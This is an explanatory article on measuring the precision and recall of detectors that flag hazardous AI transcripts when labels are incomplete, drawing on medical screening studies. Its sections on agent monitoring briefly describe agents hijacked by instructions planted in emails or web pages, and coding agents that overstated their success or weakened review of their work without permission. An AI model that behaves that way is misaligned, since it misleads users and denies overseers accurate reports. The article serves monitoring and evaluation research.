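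When the only labels are incident reports, only positives remain once unlabelled transcripts are left out. No flag can then count as a false alarm, so any detector that flags at least one reported hazard has a measured precision of 100%. A program that flagged all million transcripts would score 100% on both precision and recall. For the detector whose true precision is 12%, this method gives 100%, while counting unlabelled transcripts as negatives gave 3%. Measured recall is again right on average, because hazards are reported at random.

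### How verification bias arises

Medical statisticians call the distortion in the alert-review column verification bias. It arises when a detector's verdict affects which cases people check. The counts show how it works:

1. Staff read only the flagged transcripts, so they confirm 120 of the 200 hazards and never see the other 80.
2. The evaluator drops the unread transcripts. This removes 80 from the denominator of recall and nothing from the numerator, and 120/200 becomes 120/120.
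3. The same step removes 998,920 harmless transcripts that the detector correctly passed over. Specificity falls from 998,920/999,800 to 0/880.

Recall therefore rises and specificity falls. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) describe the same effects in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* for studies in which only patients who test positive receive the definitive test.

Most teams read at least a few unflagged cases, which makes the bias smaller but rarely removes it. Let $v_1$ be the share of flagged cases that people judge and $v_0$ the share of unflagged cases, and suppose they choose at random within each group. Of all positives, a share $v_1R$ is then both flagged and judged, and a share $v_0(1-R)$ is judged but unflagged. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a judged positive is a flagged one:

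$$\frac{\text{measured recall}}{1-\text{measured recall}} = \frac{v_1}{v_0} \times \frac{R}{1-R}$$

The same argument applied to negatives gives

$$\frac{\text{measured false positive rate}}{1-\text{measured false positive rate}} = \frac{v_1}{v_0} \times \frac{F}{1-F}$$

Uneven checking multiplies both odds by the same factor. If staff judge flagged cases a hundred times as often as unflagged ones, the measured odds are a hundred times too high for recall and for the false positive rate. At the default threshold, with every flagged transcript judged, the expected figures are:

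| Unflagged transcripts judged | Hidden positives found | Measured recall (true: 60%) | Measured specificity (true: 99.91%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 9,990 (1%) | 0.8 | 99.3% | 91.9% |
| 99,900 (10%) | 8 | 94% | 99.1% |
| 499,500 (50%) | 40 | 75% | 99.8% |
| 999,000 (all) | 80 | 60% | 99.91% |

A team could read almost 100,000 unflagged transcripts, a hundred times its normal workload, and still report a recall of 94% if it pooled all its judged cases. The extra labels contain the information needed for a much better estimate, but pooling wastes it by counting each unflagged transcript that staff read as one case when it represents ten.

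Evaluators sometimes check every case but use a weaker check for those the detector did not flag. Pavlou and colleagues call this differential verification and warn that it tends to overstate both sensitivity and specificity. An AI company would have this problem if experts read the flagged transcripts and a weaker automatic filter cleared the rest.

### How large the bias can be in medicine

*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) illustrates both kinds of verification bias. It evaluates a test for breast cancer in which a doctor draws cells from a breast tumour with a thin needle and a specialist looks for signs of cancer. The study used the records of 1,740 women with 1,820 tumours who were seen at the Gustave Roussy Institute in France between April 2004 and March 2007.

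The definitive check is histology, the examination of a piece of tissue. It is expensive and invasive, so doctors mainly used it when the needle test, a scan or a physical examination gave cause for concern. They followed most of the other tumours with breast imaging for 18 months. These are the counts for the tumours with a clear needle result:

| Needle test | Histology: cancer | Histology: no cancer | Follow-up: cancer | Follow-up: no cancer | Lost to follow-up |
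|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 803 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 26 |
| Negative | 24 | 115 | 1 | 471 | 160 |

El Chamieh and colleagues first left out the tumours lost to follow-up and treated imaging as equal to histology. On that basis, the needle test caught 815 of 840 cancers, a sensitivity of 97%. Leaving out every tumour without histology also gives 97% (803 of 827).

They then applied the Begg and Greenes correction, which assumes that unchecked tumours are cancerous as often as checked tumours with the same test result. Of the 139 needle-negative tumours checked by histology, 24 (17%) were cancerous. Applying that share to the 632 needle-negative tumours without histology adds about 109 missed cancers, which lowers sensitivity to 841 out of 974, or 86%. Specificity stays at 99.8%, because histology had found one false alarm among 804 positive results and the correction adds none.

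The fall of 11 points is probably too large. If 17% of the unchecked negatives had cancer, the 472 that doctors followed with imaging would have included about 80 cancers, but the follow-up found only one. El Chamieh and colleagues took imaging follow-up to be about 85% accurate, and at that accuracy it would not have missed 79 of 80 cancers. More likely, doctors chose the more worrying negatives for histology, in which case the true sensitivity is nearer 97%. A second method that also took account of the patient's age, the tumour's size and the imaging category still gave 87%, but it too used the 139 needle-negative tumours that had histology to estimate how common cancer is among all needle-negative tumours.

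Well over half of the tumours in this study were cancers, whereas hazards are rare among transcripts. Slightly fewer tumours tested negative on the needle test than tested positive, so even a high rate of missed cancers among the negatives could lower sensitivity only so far. In the worked example there are 999 unflagged transcripts for every flagged one, so a hidden hazard in just 0.008% of the unflagged transcripts lowers recall from 100% to 60%.

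The 97% also leaves out 154 tumours whose needle results the specialist called suspect, meaning neither positive nor negative. Counting all of these results as errors, whatever the diagnosis, lowers sensitivity to 85% and specificity to 95%. Leaving out doubtful results may therefore matter as much as leaving out unchecked patients. Pavlou and colleagues advise against excluding doubtful results because only the clear cases remain. The same concern applies when an evaluator drops cases on which experts disagree.

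### Leaving cases out changes the mix of negatives

Dropping unlabelled cases also leaves a set that is harder to classify. The 880 harmless transcripts that staff have judged are the ones the detector scored as most suspicious out of 999,800 harmless transcripts. Any measure of how well the detector separates hazardous from harmless transcripts will therefore be lower on the judged cases than on the whole pool.

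In the worked example, joining the points for the four threshold settings with straight lines gives an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of about 0.92 for the full pool, but about 0.78 for the 1,000 reviewed alerts alone. The detector and its scores are the same, but the AUC is lower because the reviewed alerts leave out the easy negatives.

Other ways of choosing cases err in the opposite direction, making a test look better than it is. Pavlou and colleagues describe this problem in studies that recruit known patients and healthy people separately, because the patients tend to be unusually sick and the others unusually healthy. They cite a review of 184 diagnostic studies, in which this design overstated performance threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population.

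*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) measures how much the choice of negatives matters for AI monitoring. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. The detectors in the study read the record of an agent's session and score it for signs of a hijack. One detector was a simple statistical model whose inputs were the tools the agent had called and ten other features, such as the length of the session.

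The test data came from AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic sessions, and contained 831 hijacked sessions, 600 ordinary harmless sessions and 225 "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that resemble hijacked ones. The statistical model had an AUC of 0.879. Abbasi and colleagues set its threshold on separate training data. At that threshold, it caught 77% of the hijacked sessions but also flagged 12% of the ordinary sessions and 39% of the hard negatives.

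Abbasi and colleagues then calculated what its precision would be if 2% of sessions were hijacked:

| Negatives included | False positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary sessions and hard negatives, as in the test data | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Recall, threshold and prevalence are the same in every row, but precision varies threefold. An evaluator who leaves out the awkward harmless cases would expect between seven and eight false alarms for every real hijack, while one who keeps only those harmless cases would expect about 25. The false positive rate also varies, so a rate measured on one pool applies to another only if both have the same mix of negatives.

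Abbasi and colleagues found a larger effect when they tested the same model on another benchmark, AgentDojo. Its recorded sessions included 392 harmless ones, 2,294 successful hijacks of the agent and 4,987 failed attempts. Without the failed attempts, the model's AUC was 0.473, no better than guessing. Including them as negatives raised it to 0.626, because the model scored them lower than the harmless sessions. For AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, including the failed attempts lowered the AUC only from 0.930 to 0.916.

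Abbasi and colleagues could show the result both ways because people had already decided how to label the failed attacks. An evaluator can't run that check when the omitted cases have no labels. A routine data-cleaning rule can also change the mix of cases. Abbasi and colleagues removed sessions with fewer than two tool calls, which took out 38% of the harmless AgentDojo sessions and 3% of the hijacked ones. They warn that this filter affects which negatives remain, since session length alone partly separates the two groups.

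### Re-examining only the flagged sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a recent study by the research organisation Transluce, applies alert review to a language model's verdicts. It covers 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Some came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers, and the rest came from Transluce's own staff. Transluce looked for agents that overstated their success and agents that weakened the review of their work without permission.

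Claude Opus 5, a language model, judged every session against a rubric and marked the worst cases as severe. While developing the rubrics, Transluce had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, re-examine each case marked severe. The second model wrote the best argument that the misbehaviour had not happened, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. Transluce's staff reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics.

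| | Public sessions | Severe | Transluce's own sessions | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened review | 4,990 | 1.9% | 3,671 | 0.0% |
| Overstated success | 4,788 | 1.8% | 3,627 | 0.1% |

This design can correct false alarms, as Transluce intended. With a rate near 2%, wrongly marking one harmless session in a hundred as severe would inflate the result by about half, so a sceptical second reading is valuable. But the second model received only cases that the first had marked severe, so it could remove cases from the count but never add any. Revising a rubric in response to false alarms might also make the first model miss severe cases more often.

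Transluce also compared the verdicts with a small set of transcripts labelled by people, which could reveal missed cases, but the post reports neither the result of that comparison nor the judge's recall. If every case of weakened review marked severe is real, the true rate of severe cases is the reported 1.9% divided by recall. That rate would be 2.4% if the judge caught 80% of severe cases and 3.8% if it caught half.

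Some misses are likely, because the rubrics required the first model to mark a case as severe only on strong evidence and to treat anything unknown as not severe. Transluce also found an agent's omissions harder to detect than its wrong actions, because finding an omission meant checking the entire transcript. For similar reasons, it chose not to measure behaviours such as laziness.

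## Correcting the scores without labelling more cases

Counting unlabelled transcripts as harmless multiplies precision by the label frequency. Leaving them out multiplies the odds of recall, recall / (1 − recall), by the ratio of two checking rates. An evaluator who knows the label frequency or the checking rates can correct the corresponding error without reading more transcripts. In the incident-report situation, dividing the measured precision of 3% by the label frequency of 0.25 gives the true precision of 12%.

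Finding rare hazards by reading transcripts is slow. Staff who read unflagged transcripts at random would read about 12,500 for every hazard they found. Correcting the scores takes almost no work and can be done on old results, but it requires an assumption about which hazards get labelled and, for incident reports, a number that isn't in the labels.

### The assumption about which positives get labels

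Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, gave "selected completely at random" a formal statement. Let $x$ be everything recorded about a case. Let $y=1$ if the case is positive and $s=1$ if it has a label, which only positives can have. The assumption is

$$P(s=1 \mid x, y=1) = P(s=1 \mid y=1) = c$$

Here $c$ is again the label frequency. A veiled threat must be as likely to prompt a report as a blatant one.

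A case has a label only if it is positive and somebody has labelled it, so the assumption implies

$$P(s=1 \mid x) = c \times P(y=1 \mid x)$$

An evaluator can estimate the left side because they know which cases have labels. Dividing it by $c$ gives the chance that a case with those features is positive.

In the worked example, let the detector's score be the only feature, and sort the transcripts into five bands:

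| Rank by score | Transcripts | Hazardous | Reported | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 50 | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| 51 to 200 | 150 | 44 | 11 | 7.3% |
| 201 to 1,000 | 800 | 40 | 10 | 1.25% |
| 1,001 to 5,000 | 4,000 | 48 | 12 | 0.3% |
| The rest | 995,000 | 32 | 8 | 0.0008% |

The evaluator sees every column except "Hazardous". With $c = 0.25$, the 18% in the top band becomes 72%, so 36 of those 50 transcripts should be hazardous. Nine of them have reports, which leaves 27 hidden hazards among the other 41. Elkan and Noto give a formula for the chance that one unlabelled case is positive:

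$$P(y=1 \mid x, s=0) = \frac{1-c}{c} \times \frac{P(s=1 \mid x)}{1-P(s=1 \mid x)}$$

The chance that an unreported transcript in the top band is hazardous is 3 × 0.18/0.82, or 66%, which again gives 27 hazards among the 41 unreported transcripts. An evaluator can use these chances as weights, counting each unreported transcript in the top band as 0.66 of a hazard and 0.34 of a harmless case.

A weaker assumption, proposed in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, is that a positive's chance of being labelled can depend on its recorded features. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that the chance may vary because some positives are easier to obtain or more obviously positive than others. If a positive with features $x$ has probability $e(x)$ of being labelled, each labelled positive with those features stands for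 $1/e(x)$ positives.

In a variant of the worked example, suppose 100 of the hazardous transcripts are in English and 100 are in other languages. People report 40 of the English ones and 10 of the others. The detector flags 80 of the English ones and 40 of the others, so its recall is still 60%. But of the 50 reported hazards, it should flag 32 in English and 4 in other languages, for a measured recall of 72%. Counting each English report 2.5 times and each of the others 10 times gives 120 flagged hazards out of 200, the correct recall of 60%.

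The weaker assumption is more plausible but harder to use, because the evaluator needs two reporting rates instead of one. It also covers only recorded features. If people overlook subtle hazards and no field in the data measures subtlety, weighting by language won't help. No weight can account for a kind of hazard that nobody ever reports.

### Formulas for the corrected scores

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* derives corrections for the usual scores. As before, let $h$ be the share of unlabelled cases that are positive, $R$ the recall and $F$ the true false positive rate. Recall needs no correction when labels fall at random. Counting unlabelled cases as negatives gives a measured false positive rate of $(1-h)F + hR$, and solving for $F$ gives

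$$F = \frac{\text{measured false positive rate} - hR}{1-h}$$

In the incident-report situation, this brings the measured 0.097% back to the true 0.088%.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) follows from its meaning as the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative. When unlabelled cases stand in for negatives, the comparison case is itself positive with probability $h$. The labelled positive then wins half the time, since the two come from the same distribution. With probability $1-h$ the comparison case is a real negative, and the labelled positive wins as often as the true AUC says. So

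$$\text{measured AUC} = \frac{h}{2} + (1-h)\,\text{AUC}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \frac{\text{measured AUC} - h/2}{1-h}$$

The paper's precision formula, $hR$ divided by the measured false positive rate, gives precision among the unlabelled cases alone, which in the example is 90 hazards in 970 flags, or 9.3%. Adding the 30 reported hazards that the detector flagged gives 120 hazards in 1,000 flags, or 12%. Dividing the measured precision by $c$ gives the same 12% in one step.

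The formulas also allow for mistaken labels. Let $t$ be the share of labelled positives that really are positive. Then

$$R = \frac{(1-h) \times \text{measured recall} - (1-t) \times \text{measured false positive rate}}{t-h}$$

For a rare hazard, this is close to measured recall divided by $t$. If one report in ten is wrong, a true recall of 60% is measured as 54%, and dividing by 0.9 gives 60% again. This assumes that the detector flags wrongly reported transcripts at the same rate as other harmless ones. It probably flags them more often, because whatever led a person to report a harmless conversation may also trigger the detector.

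Ramola and colleagues extended the method to four summary scores, including two that have not come up yet. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the detector's verdicts and the truth. In an artificial case with exactly known distributions, a quarter of the unlabelled cases were positive, a quarter of the labelled ones were mistakes, and one case in ten had a label. These were the best values over all thresholds:

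| Score | True | Measured, with unlabelled cases as negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| F-measure | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| MCC | 0.66 | 0.22 |

When the hazard is rare, however, balanced accuracy computed from the incident-report labels is right to within a hundredth of a point, because it depends only on recall and the false positive rate. MCC falls by half, from 0.27 to 0.13. For a rare hazard with correct labels, measured MCC is roughly the true value times the square root of the label frequency.

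### Why the data do not fix the label frequency

All of these corrections take $c$ or $h$ as given. Here is what happens to the default threshold when the evaluator assumes different values:

| Assumed label frequency | Implied hazardous transcripts | Corrected precision | Corrected false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 3% | 0.097% |
| 50% | 100 | 6% | 0.094% |
| 25% (true) | 200 | 12% | 0.088% |
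| 18% | 278 | 17% | 0.083% |
| 10% | 500 | 30% | 0.070% |

An evaluator who assumes that people report half of all hazards gets a precision of 6%, half the true value. The evaluator cannot detect this error from the data, because 100 hazards with half of them reported would produce the same 50 reports, spread over the same score bands, as 200 hazards with a quarter of them reported.

The data do rule out the last row. Nine of the top 50 transcripts have reports, and if those were a tenth of the hazards in that band, the 50 transcripts would contain 90 hazards. The label frequency therefore can't be below 18%, the highest share reported in any band. So the reports alone put the number of hazards between 50 and 278, and even the upper figure is uncertain because it is based on nine reports.

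Narrowing the range to a single estimate requires another assumption. Elkan and Noto train a model to predict which cases have labels and give three ways to estimate $c$ from its predictions. The first averages the predictions for the labelled cases, the second divides the sum of those predictions by the sum for all cases, and the third takes the highest prediction. They prefer the first because an average is less noisy than a maximum. In their example, with 500 positives, 1,000 negatives and a true $c$ of 0.2, the average over 20 labelled cases was 0.1928.

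The proof behind the average assumes that every labelled case has features that make it certainly positive. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* calls this a strong assumption because it means that positives and negatives never look alike, but hazardous and harmless transcripts often do. With the score bands as the model, the average prediction over the 50 reported hazards is 5.2%, which implies 966 hazards and a precision of 58%. It also implies 174 hazards in the top 50 transcripts, which is impossible, so an evaluator who checked would know that the estimate was wrong. A model that used more information than the detector's score might do better, but only if it could tell nearly all hazards apart from harmless transcripts.

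Later methods are closer to the third estimator. They look for the region where labelled positives are most concentrated relative to unlabelled cases, and assume that nearly everything there is positive. The formal version of this assumption is called irreducibility, and without some such condition the problem is, in the paper's words, "ill-posed". In the worked example the region is the top band, and the method would estimate a label frequency of 18%. Since only 72% of that band is hazardous, the estimate is 0.72 times the true 25%, and corrected precision is 17% instead of 12%. Whenever the purest region still contains some negatives, the estimated label frequency will be too low and corrected precision too high.

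Chance also adds uncertainty. With nine reports in 50 transcripts, a standard 95% interval for the reported share runs from about 10% to 31%, so corrected precision at the default threshold could be anywhere in that range.

### Estimates when few unlabelled cases are positive

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* tested the corrections on 12 public data sets by hiding labels at random. It corrected the scores once with the true values of $h$ and $t$, and once with estimates from an algorithm called AlphaMax. Three of the data sets had an $h$ of about 9%, the lowest in the study. These are average errors for the area under the precision-recall curve when every label was correct:

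| Data set | True area | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected with true values | Error, corrected with estimates | Error in estimated $t-h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.478 | 0.158 | 0.029 | 0.382 | 0.238 |
| Pageblock | 0.840 | 0.710 | 0.161 | 0.198 | 0.413 |
| Landsat | 0.882 | 0.265 | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.035 |

The estimated correction made the scores much more accurate on Landsat and Pageblock. On Bank it more than doubled the error, and it also raised the error in the AUC from 0.042 to between 0.088 and 0.115, depending on the version of the method. The paper's conclusion that corrected scores were "uniformly more accurate" therefore doesn't hold for its own Bank results. Of the three data sets, Bank is also the one where the classifier separates positives from negatives least well, so it is the closest to a hard hazard-detection problem.

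In the worked example $h$ is 0.015%, nearly 600 times smaller than in any of those 12 data sets. The smallest average error in $t-h$ with correct labels was 0.006. An error of that size in $h$ alone would add 6,000 nonexistent hazards to the estimate for a pool that holds 200. The estimators measure how much of the unlabelled data looks like the labelled positives. When the true share of positives is close to zero, a slight resemblance among a million harmless cases outweighs the real positives.

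Ramola and colleagues repeated the exercise on 14 biomedical data sets, with 50 runs each. They kept ten unlabelled cases for every labelled one and varied the share of mistaken labels from 0 to 30%. With the true values of $h$ and $t$, the corrected scores were almost perfect. With estimated values, they were usually a little too high, as expected from the worked example. Ramola and colleagues advise reporting the estimates of $h$ and $t$ next to the corrected scores, so that readers can judge whether the estimates are plausible. Both studies, like that of Luo and colleagues, hid labels at random, so neither tested the selection assumption.

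An evaluator may do better to take the prevalence from a source outside the data. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* gives the example of diabetes, which health-insurance records undercount but whose prevalence medical researchers have published. If the insured population resembles the one studied, the evaluator can calculate the label frequency from the published rate and the number of recorded diagnoses. A new kind of AI misbehaviour usually has no such published rate.

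*SCARCE* measures a detector's precision and recall on a calibration set of labelled conversations, then uses them to estimate how often users jailbreak a language model, meaning that they get it to break its safety rules. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, its estimates differed by 2.6% on average from reference values obtained by direct sampling. Those reference values were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate to within a few per cent. For a second style of attack, *SCARCE* gave a similar result after the detector's precision and recall were measured again. A team that did not know the attackers had changed their methods would have had no reason to recalibrate.

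### Bounds in place of a single estimate

An evaluator who has only a rough idea of $h$ can still report a range. The method in *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* assumes that hidden positives score like the known ones, and works as follows:

1. Calculate recall on the known positives at a given threshold, with a confidence interval.
2. Multiply the number of unlabelled cases by $h$ to get the number of hidden positives.
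3. Suppose that the detector flags hidden positives at the top of the recall interval, and fill in the four-way table. This gives the lowest possible false positive rate and the highest possible precision.
4. Repeat with the bottom of the interval for the opposite limits.

Nobody has to decide which unlabelled cases are the positive ones, because the table needs only counts.

At the default threshold, the 50 reported hazards give a recall of 60%, with an interval of 46% to 74%. If the evaluator knows that 150 hazards are hidden, this interval implies that the detector flags between 69 and 111 of them. Adding the 30 reported hazards it flags puts precision between 9.9% and 14.1%. If the evaluator knows only that the pool holds between 150 and 250 hazards in total, the precision range widens, running from 7.6% to 17.8%.

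The second calculation relies on the paper's proof that, for any detector better than chance, too low a value of $h$ makes its performance curves look worse and too high a value makes them look better. Lower and upper limits for $h$ therefore give lower and upper limits for the scores. Counting every unlabelled case as negative is equivalent to setting $h$ to zero, so it gives pessimistic scores when the labels are random.

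The paper tested its bounds on a forest-cover data set with 20,000 positives and 20,000 negatives. It kept the labels of 1,000 positives and hid all other labels, so about 49% of the unlabelled cases were positive. With the correct $h$, the bounds followed the true curves closely. They were wider for the precision-recall curve than for the ROC curve, especially at low recall, and the paper warns that precision-recall curves are of limited use when $h$ is only a rough guess. Hazard detectors usually run at strict thresholds, where recall is low and the operator wants to know the precision.

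### Correcting for alerts that staff check more often

The correction for verification bias uses the same weighting idea. The operator is in a stronger position here because it knows how many flagged and unflagged transcripts its own staff have checked, whereas nobody knows what share of hazards the public reports.

Begg and Greenes published the standard method in 1983. Let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of positives among the flagged and unflagged cases that people have checked. If the checked cases in each group are typical of that group, the flagged cases contain $n_1p_1$ positives and the unflagged ones $n_0p_0$. It follows that

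$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_1p_1}{n_1p_1 + n_0p_0}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{n_1(1-p_1)}{n_1(1-p_1) + n_0(1-p_0)}$$

If staff check every flagged transcript and a random tenth of the others, they can expect to find 120 hazards in the first group and 8 in the second. Pooling the two groups gives a recall of 120 out of 128, or 94%. The correction multiplies the 8 by ten, which gives a recall of 120 out of 200, or 60%.

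The assumption behind it is that, once the detector's verdict is known, whether a case gets checked has nothing to do with whether it is positive:

$$P(y=1 \mid \text{verdict}, \text{checked}) = P(y=1 \mid \text{verdict})$$

Statisticians call this "missing at random". Staff can check flagged cases far more often than unflagged ones, but they can't pick out the unflagged cases that look suspicious. If the unflagged transcripts they chose were twice as likely to be hazardous as a typical one, they would find 16 hazardous cases, and the correction would give an estimate of 160 misses and a recall of 43%. Something similar probably happened with the breast tumours that El Chamieh and colleagues studied.

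When staff review only alerts, they check no unflagged cases, so $p_0$ is zero divided by zero. Recall could be anywhere from 0.01% to 100% depending on $p_0$, and the formula can't narrow that range.

### Three screening tests for prostate cancer

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) applied the correction to data very close to that situation, from IP1-PROSTAGRAM, a British study that screened men from the general population for prostate cancer. Each man had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). The study offered a biopsy to every man with at least one positive result.

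Of the 403 men with complete results, 166 had a biopsy, which found clinically significant cancer in 16. The other 237 were 17 men who had a positive result but withdrew and 220 who were negative on all three tests. Only one man with three negative results had a biopsy, because a computer system that also read the scans had marked a lesion on his scan.

Three tests have eight possible combinations of results. Day and colleagues extended Begg and Greenes's method by calculating the share of biopsied men with each combination who had cancer, then applying that share to the men without a biopsy who had the same results.

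They also tried multiple imputation, which fills in the missing diagnoses many times over:

1. Fit a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, that predicts cancer from the three test results in the biopsied men.
2. Use it to calculate each other man's chance of cancer, and draw a diagnosis at random with that chance.
3. Compute sensitivity and specificity for all 403 men as if the drawn diagnoses were real.
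4. Repeat 100 times, average the results, and widen the confidence intervals to reflect how much they vary between rounds.

A common guideline for logistic regression is to have at least ten positives per input, but this model had 16 positives for three inputs. Day and colleagues therefore also ran a version with Firth's correction, a penalty that reduces bias in small samples.

| | Biopsied men only | Begg and Greenes | Multiple imputation | Imputation with Firth's correction |
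|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 16 | 18 | 19 | 16 |
| MRI sensitivity | 87.5% | 87.9% | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| MRI specificity | 50.7% | 78.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Ultrasound sensitivity | 56.3% | 56.3% | 53.7% | 56.3% |
| Ultrasound specificity | 49.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| PSA sensitivity | 37.5% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 37.5% |
| PSA specificity | 80.7% | 91.6% | 91.5% | 91.5% |

All three corrections raise specificity by 11 to 29 points, and this part of the result is reliable. Most of the 220 men with three negative tests certainly had no significant cancer, and leaving them out had removed most of the true negatives. Specificity would hardly change if a few of these men did have significant cancer.

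The corrected sensitivity is less certain. Day and colleagues report that sensitivity stayed much the same under every method, and they recommend multiple imputation because it gives similar answers with less work when there are several tests. But the Begg and Greenes method estimated the cancer rate among the 220 men from a single man's biopsy. If he had had cancer, the method would have counted all 220 men as having it. He evidently did not, so it counted none, and the two extra cancers in the table must come from the 17 men who withdrew. If 2% of the 220 had significant cancer, MRI's sensitivity would fall from 88% to about 71%.

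Multiple imputation assigns these men a probability of cancer even without biopsies from similar men, because the regression extrapolates from men with one, two or three positive tests to men with none. Its agreement with the Begg and Greenes method is weak evidence that either is right, since almost no data exist on the group where both could be wrong. Day and colleagues report that the version with Firth's correction assigned cancer to none of the 237 men. This is odd, because nine of the men who withdrew had a positive MRI, and about 16% of the biopsied men with a positive MRI had cancer.

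Day and colleagues acknowledge that the Begg and Greenes method can't work if nobody with a negative screen has the definitive test. They consider the one biopsy enough to apply the method to their data, and it is enough to keep the formula from dividing by zero. For future studies, they pass on the recommendation to give the definitive test to a random share of people with negative screens as well.

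## Labelling a random sample of the unflagged cases

Day and colleagues pass on the advice to have people judge a random sample of the unflagged cases, and this also applies to transcripts. The argument for this is that no other labels can show how much a detector missed, since alert review covers none of the misses and incident reports cover only those that somebody noticed. Random selection also meets the condition behind Begg and Greenes's correction, because the checked cases differ from the rest only by chance, and the evaluator can calculate how large the resulting error is likely to be.

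### Giving each label its proper weight

The unflagged cases don't all need the same chance of selection, as long as the evaluator knows each one's chance and none is zero. Let $p_i$ be the chance that case $i$ enters the sample, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the case is hazardous and 0 if it is not. The estimate is

$$\text{estimated hazards} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

Case $i$ enters the sample with probability $p_i$ and, if sampled, adds $y_i/p_i$ to the estimate, so on average it adds $p_i \times y_i/p_i = y_i$. Summed over all cases, the estimate therefore equals the true number of hazards on average. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

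Staff judged every flagged transcript and a random 1% of the others (about 10,000). Pooling these labels without weights gave a recall of 99.3%. When each flagged transcript counts once and each sampled unflagged transcript counts 100 times, the 0.8 hazards expected in the sample represent 80 missed hazards, and recall is 60%.

A study of heart screening in Uganda shows the same error on real data. Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues (2026), in *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, tested how well nurses with handheld ultrasound devices could find rheumatic heart disease, which damages the heart valves. Between September and November 2024 the nurses screened 11,198 schoolchildren. Every child who screened positive then had a full heart scan, as did a random sample of those who screened negative, and a panel of experts read the scans without knowing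 the nurses' results. These are the counts after leaving out children with other heart conditions:

| Nurse's result | Children | Had the full scan | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 503 | 503 | 98 | 405 |
| Negative | 10,656 | 3,299 | 24 | 3,275 |

Pooling the scanned children gives a sensitivity of 98/122, or 80.3%. But each scanned child who screened negative represents about 3.2 children, so the 24 missed cases represent about 78, and sensitivity falls to 56%. Rwebembera and colleagues used multiple imputation and got a corrected figure of 60.0%. The difference probably comes from age. They matched the negative sample to the ages of the children who screened positive, so it was older than the rest, and their imputation took age into account.

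The corrected sensitivity has a 95% interval of 46.6% to 73.5%. When planning the study, Rwebembera and colleagues calculated that 29 diseased children would be enough to measure sensitivity to within 10 percentage points. They found 122, but the interval was still wider than planned. The calculation assumed a sensitivity of 92% and did not allow for the extra uncertainty that arises because each missed case in the sample represents several children.

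The missed cases were milder. Twenty of the 24 were at the earliest stage, compared with 55 of the 98 that the nurses caught, and none was at either of the two advanced stages. This is only weak evidence that the nurses rarely miss advanced cases, because they caught just two. If there had been eight advanced cases among the 10,656 children who screened negative, a sample of this size would still have had about a 5% chance of including none of them.

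### What 10,000 labels can show

About one in 137 of the Ugandan children who screened negative had the disease. Only one unflagged transcript in about 12,500 is hazardous, so a sample the size of the Ugandan one would contain 0.26 hazards on average. Even the larger sample of 10,000 gives very different answers depending on luck:

| Hazards found in 10,000 unflagged transcripts | How often | Estimated misses (true: 80) | Estimated recall (true: 60%) | 95% interval for recall |
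|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0 | 100% | 29% or higher |
| 1 | 36% | 100 | 55% | 18% to 98% |
| 2 | 14% | 200 | 38% | 14% to 83% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 300 or more | 29% or lower | |

The estimated number of misses is right on average, but no single audit can produce an estimate of 80. Nearly half of audits find no misses, and Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that this can give a "misleading impression of perfect recall".

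The limit in the first row comes from a short calculation. Let $h$ again be the share of unlabelled cases that are positive. The chance that $n$ random cases contain no positive is

$$(1-h)^n \approx e^{-nh}$$

If a fraction $h$ of the unflagged cases are hazardous, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains no hazards falls to 5% when $nh$ is about 3. An evaluator who finds none can therefore rule out any $h$ above about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 labels the limit is 0.03%, or about 300 of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts. If the detector caught 120 hazards and missed 300, its recall would be 29%.

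A larger clean sample, of about 25,000 transcripts, would show that the detector missed at most 120 hazards and so that recall is at least 50%. But if there are 80 hazards among the unflagged transcripts, a sample that size contains two on average and is clean only 13% of the time. The team would usually have to estimate recall from two or three hazards.

To find ten misses on average, staff would need to judge about 125,000 unflagged transcripts. At two minutes each, that would take more than 4,000 hours. If they found exactly ten, the estimated recall would be 60%, with an interval of roughly 45% to 76%.

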